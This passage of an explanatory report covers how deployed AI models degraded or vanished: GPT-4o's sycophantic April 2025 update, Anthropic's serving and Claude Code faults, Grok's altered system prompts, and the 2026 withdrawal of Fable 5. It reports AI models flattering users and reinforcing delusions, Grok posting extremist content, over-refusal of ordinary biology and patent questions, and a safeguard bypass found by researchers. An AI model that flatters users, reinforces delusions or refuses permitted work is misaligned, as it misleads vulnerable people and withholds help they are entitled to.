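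### Why the review missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, which dealt mostly with malicious users, and asked expert staff to try the model. It then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and those users seemed to like it.

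Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the A/B test also helped engineers choose among versions of the update. The engineers had made many candidates and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. When they tested these on users, the users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A company that repeatedly chooses the version users like best may end up with a flattering one, even if it never trains on thumbs data.

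The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward signal, because both relied on what users liked in the moment. CrowdStrike's safeguards failed together for a similar reason, since none of them involved reading field 21.

OpenAI says that some of the people who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times, however, that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The two accounts may describe different stages or different people, but if the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI suggested.

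OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had begun developing its own tests but had not finished them. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's decision was understandable at the time. Expert testers may dislike a change in tone that most users prefer, and a company that let every vague objection outweigh its measurements would release very little. But here the objection concerned something OpenAI had not measured. It could have delayed the release long enough to test how HH responded to bad business plans.

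### A fault that users rewarded

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, while OpenAI began its rollback three days after completing the release. Unlike a computer crash, the fault in OpenAI's update appealed to users, who rated the faulty version highly and returned to it more often. As a result, most of OpenAI's measurements before release were misleading.

The complaints came from people who noticed the flattery and disliked it. The people most at risk believed it, so they had little reason to complain. Goldman admits to enjoying the praise before wondering whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea.

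Rolling back a sycophantic model also repairs less of the damage than fixing an outage, after which most customers can resume their work. People who have already acted on the model's bad advice must still live with the results.

Automatic monitoring can still catch a change in behaviour if it measures the right thing. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of a different model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. Similar monitoring would have helped in April only if it had measured sycophancy.

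### Who received the update

The update did not change every product built on GPT-4o. OpenAI described it as an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and API customers could choose from three kinds of model name.

| How the customer reached GPT-4o | Did the April update arrive? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes |
| API, using chatgpt-4o-latest | Uncertain, but probably not on 25 April |
| API, using gpt-4o | No |
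| API, using a dated snapshot | No |

Even in ChatGPT, 500 million weekly users is an upper limit on how many people HH reached. HH was available to everyone for only about three days before the rollback began, some weekly users didn't use ChatGPT on those days, and paying customers could choose other models.

It is unclear whether the update reached chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias that OpenAI introduced in August 2024 to follow whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using. On 25 April, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the new version was available in ChatGPT but not yet through the API. The next day, The Decoder wrote that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model.

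OpenAI's records do not establish whether it moved the alias to HH. Its release notes for the March version name the alias, but those for the April version do not mention the API. Its API changelog has no entry for the alias in April, but it also has none in March, when the alias did change. Neowin's report is better evidence than The Decoder's because it is about this release, whereas The Decoder may have been describing how the alias normally worked. OpenAI could still have moved the alias to HH over the weekend.

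Any developers who did receive HH this way would have had a somewhat different experience from ChatGPT's users, because developers write their own system prompts. Neither ChatGPT's instruction to match the user's tone nor Sunday night's correction would have applied to them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the alias in February 2026, so outsiders can no longer examine it.

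The evidence on the other names is much clearer. The plain name gpt-4o was also an alias, but a reply in *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that it pointed to a snapshot from August 2024. The newest dated snapshot was from November 2024. OpenAI had planned to turn the March version into a dated model too, but a user in another thread, *New Update to ( gpt-4o-2025-03-26 ) is not available on dashboard*, thought this never happened. OpenAI's changelog supports that view, since it lists no new dated version of the general GPT-4o model over the following year. An insurer whose claims agent used gpt-4o or one of its snapshots would have noticed no change in April 2025.

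### Promises and criticism

In its longer explanation, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

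Willison compared the explanation to "a good outage postmortem". Other readers thought it left out too much. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the new disclosures but objected that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs data as a reward. He also wanted a test for every behaviour in the Model Spec, because a test for sycophancy would not catch the next unexpected fault. He quotes John Pressman, who complained that outsiders still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had been careless or had taken every reasonable precaution and failed anyway.

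Emmett Shear, who briefly led OpenAI in 2023, argued that no reward signal should come from users, because a model that learns from one will learn to manipulate people. Excluding user signals would remove the incentive to flatter during training, but OpenAI would then have to rely more heavily on its own tests, which can miss faults that user feedback reveals. OpenAI chose to keep the feedback and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, though it did not explain how it would measure that.

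Some users suspected a commercial motive. One argued in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the company had trained GPT-4o to flatter people so that they would spend longer with it. OpenAI's explanation lists "usage patterns" as something A/B tests measure, but omits that HH brought users back more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported this seven months later. Their reporting shows that return visits counted in HH's favour, which partly supports the suspicion, but it does not show that anyone set out to build a flattering model. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful to users.

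### OpenAI's record since the rollback

OpenAI has kept at least part of its promise to announce small updates. Its note on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o began with "Bug fixes and performance improvements", and OpenAI admitted there that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. In January 2026, it announced that it had edited a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in March that it had reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe" in GPT-5.3 Instant. Neither 2026 note lists known limitations, which OpenAI had also promised to include. OpenAI also cut one model's thinking time on 10 January 2026 but first mentioned it in the release notes in early February.

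Users can now choose a personality for ChatGPT, which OpenAI also promised after the rollback. But the conflict between what users like and what is good for them has continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o after they protested. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year.

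In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked whether the company had solved the problem. He had earlier told Goldman that training a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid flattery that people would notice.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this question in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. In October 2025 they held 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half in ChatGPT and half through the API. Another AI model played a trusting user who brought up conspiracy theories, signs of mania or speculative ideas. After each of the 20 replies in a conversation, two research assistants marked every instance of certain behaviours and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The scores below are the average total ratings per reply.

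| Behaviour | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o in the API | GPT-5 in the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

In ChatGPT, the sycophancy score fell by about half from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and the score for reinforcing delusions fell by 70%. GPT-5 still flattered the user more than it pushed back, and the small rise in pushback is within the margin of error. These figures are rough because each column covers only 14 conversations and the two assistants often disagreed about sycophancy. Their scores for individual replies had a correlation of just 0.21. The GPT-4o tested was not HH, the version OpenAI had withdrawn months before. Neither model is still available in ChatGPT, so the scores do not show how sycophantic its current models are.

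OpenAI had presented the two API aliases in this study as the models behind ChatGPT, yet GPT-4o reinforced delusions almost twice as much through the API as in ChatGPT. A developer could not have learned how either one behaved by testing the other.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their results for gpt-5-chat-latest with an earlier benchmark's results for the same alias in August 2025. Both sets of results used the same 14 opening prompts and the same AI model as grader. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about tenfold, but by October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour. One possible cause is an update on 3 October that trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI announced that update for ChatGPT, but the announcement did not mention the API.

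## Quality faults introduced without changing the model

A provider can make a model's answers worse without changing its weights, by changing the serving software that runs the model or the product layer around it. Faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded Claude in August and September 2025, and changes to the product layer of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did the same in March and April 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT, by contrast, changed the model's weights.

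| Kind of fault | What changes | Who gets worse answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fault | The weights | Anyone using that version of the model | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 |
| Serving fault | The software or machines that run the weights | Customers whose requests reach the affected machines | Claude, August 2025 |
| Product-layer fault | The instructions, settings or conversation history sent to the model | Users of that product | Claude Code, March 2026 |

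An answer depends on the model's weights, on what the product layer sends to the model, and on how the serving software picks each token from the probabilities the model computes.

Suppose the insurer's agent asks how badly a car door is damaged, and the model gives "minor" a probability of 90%, "moderate" 8% and "severe" 2%. If a bug removes the most likely word from the list, the software chooses between the other two in the same 4:1 ratio as before, so the agent records "moderate" 80% of the time and "severe" 20%. If the product layer instead leaves out the policyholder's email describing the damage, the probabilities change. In both cases the model is unchanged and the insurer gets a correctly formatted record.

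### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that overlapped for part of that summer.

The earliest fault was in routing. Anthropic was preparing servers for a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of one million tokens. On 5 August its router began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to those servers by mistake. Short requests got worse answers there, though Anthropic did not explain why. On 29 August it made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work among machines, and many more short requests were misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

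About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that the server that answered a user usually got the follow-up messages too. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 15% of users who sent 20 messages would get at least one bad answer, but only about 1% would get more than one. With perfectly sticky routing, 0.8% of users would get 20 bad answers in a row and everyone else would get none. The average rate of bad answers is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing the few affected users would be sure that the model had got worse, and other users wouldn't be able to confirm it.

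On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault had a longer history. Before picking a token, Anthropic's software narrows the choice to the most likely tokens, whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 99%. This requires ranking the tokens, which is hard when the model is spread across tens of chips. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that turns code into instructions for the chip) converted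 some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Steps run at different precisions could rank different tokens highest, which caused the software to lose the top one. Anthropic added a workaround.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the likeliest tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. A compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results. Whether this happened depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which unrelated operations ran before and after, and even whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

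| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's API | Amazon's and Google's clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix released from 4 September and complete by 16 September | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's, under 0.0004% on Google's |
| Wrong tokens made likely | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August for Opus; 25 August–2 September for Sonnet 4 | Unaffected |
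| Likeliest tokens lost | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Unaffected |

Customers on the two outside clouds were almost entirely unaffected. Choosing a dated snapshot did not protect customers on Anthropic's own API, because Anthropic's promise about snapshots does not cover the serving software. The fix was itself a small upstream change. Anthropic warned that the corrected method might include slightly different tokens near the threshold, so a few customers might want to adjust their settings.

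Engineers elsewhere drew different lessons. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether running on three kinds of chip was worth the effect on customers. Each kind needs its own software and tests, but two of the three faults were specific to TPUs, so using several kinds also limited how far those faults spread. Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test could compare the ranking step's output with a known correct answer, which is much easier than using a benchmark to detect the same error through its effect on finished answers.

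Anthropic is unusual in describing such faults publicly, but they also occur in other serving software. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved cases in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running models, where quality fell without any error message. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of reports, was a lower score on a standard test. The causes were spread fairly evenly across the software, and 19.4% were problems of numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic.

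A bug in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a test of common sense by nearly 30%. vLLM had misapplied a feature that limits how far back the model looks in a text. When asked to total a food order, the model answered $29 in a reference program and $100 in vLLM, with plausible working both times. Developers spent months looking in the wrong places. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of 929 bugs in five programs of this kind, in which over 35% of the bugs caused something other than a crash, such as a wrong answer or a program that hung.

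### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The Claude Code faults were easier to explain, because none involved the arithmetic inside the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, traces the decline to three changes in how the product used the models. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The API was unaffected, so an insurer whose claims agent called it directly would have avoided all three faults, but could have had them if it had built the agent with the SDK.

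On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, from high to medium, after some users found that the program appeared to freeze while the model was thinking. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort, which many users with simple tasks might have preferred. Claude Code users could switch back to high, but most stayed on the default. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, subscribers to the cheaper Pro version of Cowork couldn't change the setting. After complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

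On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make old Claude Code sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally sends the whole conversation with each request, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches a processed copy so that it doesn't have to process the same text again, but deletes the copy after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, Anthropic would have to process the whole conversation again, so it decided to drop the old reasoning at that point and send less text.

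Claude Code was supposed to discard earlier reasoning once, when the session resumed. Instead it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. The model still had a record of its actions but not the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, Claude Code discarded even the reasoning from the current task. Each deletion also changed the text, so the cached copy no longer matched and the provider had to process more from scratch. This probably explains why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

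On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. On one of these tests, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

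Anthropic wrote in the same postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is defensible if "models" means the weights, but Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed when it lowered the default effort, and users who kept the default got worse answers from the same model. Anthropic announced the change in a changelog and a message inside Claude Code, though Nolan reported that many users complained the company had not highlighted it.

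### Why partial faults are hard to trace

When a service fails completely, engineers can reverse the latest change and see at once whether the service recovers. The result is harder to read when there are several partial faults. Suppose 10% of answers are bad on an ordinary day, and three faults then each independently spoil 5% of requests, so that about 23% of answers are bad. An engineer who correctly reverses one of the three changes lowers this to 19%, but might easily attribute such a small improvement to chance and conclude that the change was harmless.

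Users' reports are no clearer. In spring 2026, what a Claude Code user experienced depended on the date and on how they worked.

| Dates (2026) | Changes in force in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower default effort and the caching bug |
| 7–9 April | The caching bug |
| 10–15 April | None |
| 16–20 April | The limit on length |

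A user who had set effort back to high in early March would have noticed nothing until the caching bug arrived, and then only after leaving a session idle for an hour. To Anthropic, the combined complaints looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Similarly, when complaints rose sharply on 29 August 2025, its engineers didn't connect them to that day's change in load balancing, which seemed routine.

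Tests before release missed these faults for several reasons. In 2025 Anthropic relied on benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups, but Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the finished work can miss it. In 2026 the caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which Anthropic called a corner case, but some people use such sessions often. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

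Unrelated changes also hid faults. The 2024 workaround concealed the token selection bug until Anthropic removed the workaround. In 2026 an internal experiment and a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning made the caching bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. Anthropic's privacy rules, which limit when staff can read customers' conversations, also slowed the 2025 investigation, though most customers would probably want to keep that protection.

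The tests missed the problem with the length limit because they were too narrow, and because reliably detecting a 3% drop takes thousands of test answers. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has promised more gradual releases. After the 2025 faults, it had promised to test quality continuously on its live systems. Those tests could catch another routing error, but they would miss a fault in Claude Code unless they ran through Claude Code.

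Anthropic also disclosed the faults gradually. On 9 September 2025, its *Model output quality* (2025) reported two resolved faults, one in routing and one in token selection. It did not mention the faulty setting that had corrupted answers from Opus 4 and 4.1, though Anthropic had reversed that setting a week earlier. It said only that the company was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Customers got the full list on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

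### Users' own measurements

Some Claude Code users tried to measure the decline themselves. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted an analysis of 6,852 session files (VentureBeat, 2026). *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a report from the GitHub user benvanik (2026), contains the same data and describes a shift in Claude Code from studying code before changing it to changing it straight away.

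| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

These are large changes in recorded behaviour, and they fit the symptoms that Anthropic later confirmed, but they are weaker evidence of the cause. Judging by the percentages, the early period contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later one. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in one week of the early period to 6.3 in the next, so there was no stable baseline. The work also changed, from at most three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, across more projects. Claude wrote the report, and some of its comparisons are poor. For example, it counts 173 occasions after 8 March when a script caught the model trying to stop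 early, and none before, but the user wrote the script in response to the problem.

The biggest difficulty is timing, because reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change in Anthropic's postmortem. One possible explanation is adaptive thinking, a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 in early February that lets the model decide how much to reason about each step. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to Laurenzo that her analysis had probably misread a change that only hid the reasoning. That objection applies to her estimates of how much the model was thinking, but not to the counts of files read. Cherny also acknowledged a problem with adaptive thinking on Hacker News, where he writes as bcherny. He told another user that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, even though effort was set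 to high. Anthropic's postmortem does not list this problem among the causes.

Other measurements were less careful. The team behind BridgeBench, a test of coding and invented facts, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and that Anthropic had "nerfed" it. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized* reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft objected because the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, and results on the six shared tasks had barely changed. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure covers defects, security problems and completed tasks, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 3%, which measures the effect of one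 line of the prompt on one test.

Users also disagreed about motive, and many suspected that Anthropic was quietly rationing scarce computing power. The company admitted to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but denied that this had caused the decline. Lower effort does save computing power, whatever the reason for it, but the caching bug is poor evidence of rationing because it made requests take more computing power to process. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised the possibility that people had instead grown used to Claude and begun to notice its flaws. This may explain some complaints, but the postmortem a week later showed that many users had been right that quality had declined.

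### Grok's system prompt in 2025

The length limit in Claude Code lowered a test score by a few points. A change of similar size can alter a whole service, as xAI found with Grok on the social network X. Grok answers in public when users mention it, and the same system prompt affected everyone who asked it something.

According to xAI, someone made an unauthorised change to that prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of those claims. The replies stopped within hours. The person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, and Neowin (2025)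 notes that the company didn't identify them.

xAI promised stricter checks, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publication had some record of success. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, users who could read Grok's prompt spotted a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI removed the line as soon as they pointed it out.

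At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that prepares material for Grok on X and accidentally restored old instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes one that began "You tell it like it is". Following these instructions, Grok based its replies on existing posts on X, including extremist ones, and published antisemitic content. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), before xAI disabled the bot on X. People could still talk to Grok privately. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying model, and it fixed the fault by removing the old code.

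Both explanations are xAI's own, and outsiders can't confirm them. If the July account is right, the prompts a company posts on GitHub may not include everything the model receives, because other code can add instructions before the request reaches it. To catch the added instructions, xAI would have had to inspect the complete text that Grok received or test the finished bot on real posts before the update went live.

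## Models withdrawn by order or retired

A working model can also become unavailable because a government orders its withdrawal or the provider retires it. Customers had no warning when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. They usually get two to six months to test a replacement before a planned retirement.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred access by any foreign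 national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not itself demand a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may suggest where customers are, but not their nationality. Blocking access from other countries would not have been enough either. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, which requires a federal licence.

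Business customers made the problem harder. When the insurer's agent calls the API, the request carries a key that identifies the insurer but not the adjusters who will read the result, some of whom may be foreign nationals even if the insurer is American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies may need controls on internal tools and autonomous agents as well as on direct logins.

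A narrower restriction was possible with more time and the government's approval. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, roughly 100 of them according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds a little later.

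The government justified the order on national security grounds. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Steptoe recounts that Amazon's chief executive took the concern to senior officials, and that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, sided with the administration. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that less capable public models could produce the same results. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law. A group of security specialists asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that the restrictions deprived defenders of the best models. Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute, because the government's letter gave no specific details, according to Anthropic, and the comparison with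 other models was Anthropic's own.

The two sides settled the dispute by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. It also promised to watch for security problems, tell the government about misuse and contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

### What customers lost and what they used instead

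Published accounts cover the risk to customers much more than actual losses. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* judged the immediate impact limited, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Open's *Fable Flak* reported that some early users had not found it radically different from earlier models in regular use. Few companies would have moved a finished product to a new model within three days. The most exposed were probably early adopters and companies whose software switched to the newest model automatically. An order against a model that customers had relied on for a year would have done far more harm.

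Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, so customers could use them as backups. They would not help in a complete Anthropic outage. Buying Claude through another company's cloud had protected customers from most of the serving faults of 2025, but not from the order, which applied to the two models wherever they ran.

Anthropic directed new sessions in its own products to Opus 4.8 or another default model, according to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026). Gartner advised companies to choose a replacement for each kind of work rather than accept that substitute for everything, and to pause any work that could not tolerate a change in quality, safety behaviour or tool use. Some tasks might have to go back to people. The insurer could reasonably have let Opus 4.8 draft letters that evening and waited for test results before letting it reject claims.

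Price was not necessarily an obstacle to switching. The Next Web lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at half Fable 5's price for input tokens and three-fifths for output tokens. Noticing the withdrawal could have been harder than paying for a substitute. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notice, classifies the event as "minor", so a customer with alerts set for major incidents might have learned of it only when its requests failed.

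Fable 5 came back with the same name but somewhat different behaviour. Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that Opus 4.8 would answer the blocked requests and users would be notified. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users also complained that the model now refused basic biology questions. A writer for the law firm Steptoe had already seen Fable 5 balk at ordinary questions about pharmaceutical patents, and found it "even touchier than before" after its return (Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*). These reports are anecdotal, but Anthropic's warning is reason enough for returning customers to repeat their tests.

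### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Willison relayed the worry that this could be a sudden loss for people who relied on the model for personal advice. After complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model.

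Sam Altman then assured users of ample notice before any future retirement, as Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reports. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Users campaigning to keep the model called this a broken promise in *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). They had known since August that OpenAI wanted to retire it, but not when. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o in Custom GPTs, their own configured versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April.

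By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) estimated this to be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The real number may have been higher, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

Developers could use GPT-4o for much longer, because OpenAI retired its API versions separately.

| Version of GPT-4o | Notice given | Access ends | Days of notice |
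|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | None | August 2025 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, final retirement for most users | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| API alias chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| API snapshot from May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| API snapshots from August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated policy of giving at least six months' notice for generally available models. In a thread title on the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a poster complained of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI makes an exception for safety and compliance concerns, but its list of retirements gives no indication that either applied here.

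### How much notice providers promise

| Provider | Notice before an API model retires | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models | Possibly 2 weeks for previews; less for safety or compliance reasons |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon Bedrock and Google's own Claude service set their own dates |
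| Google (Gemini API) | "Advance notice", with no fixed number of days | Listed dates are the earliest possible |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Retirement date set at launch, 18 months ahead | Shortened notice for compliance or security problems |

Google's wording comes from a note that a developer quoted in an online exchange with the user mijoharas. Google gave about nine weeks' notice when it announced on 15 June 2026 that it would retire several image models, according to the copy of its changelog at Tech Dev Notes. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced the retirement of five Claude models between April and November 2026, each with 60 to 62 days' notice, which is close to its minimum.

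Anthropic removed Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from its API on Monday 15 June 2026, three days after the order against Fable 5. Make, a service for building automations, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation still using them would fail. A customer that had picked Fable 5 as its replacement would have had one weekend to choose another model.

These periods bind a provider only when it controls the timing. Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement". In August 2026 OpenAI's policy promised as much notice as reasonably possible when safety or compliance forced a faster retirement, but by November the policy no longer included that sentence. Anthropic now lists Fable 5 for retirement no earlier than 9 June 2027. This date gives customers the company's plans, but it could not have overridden a government order.

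### Pinned names and downloadable weights

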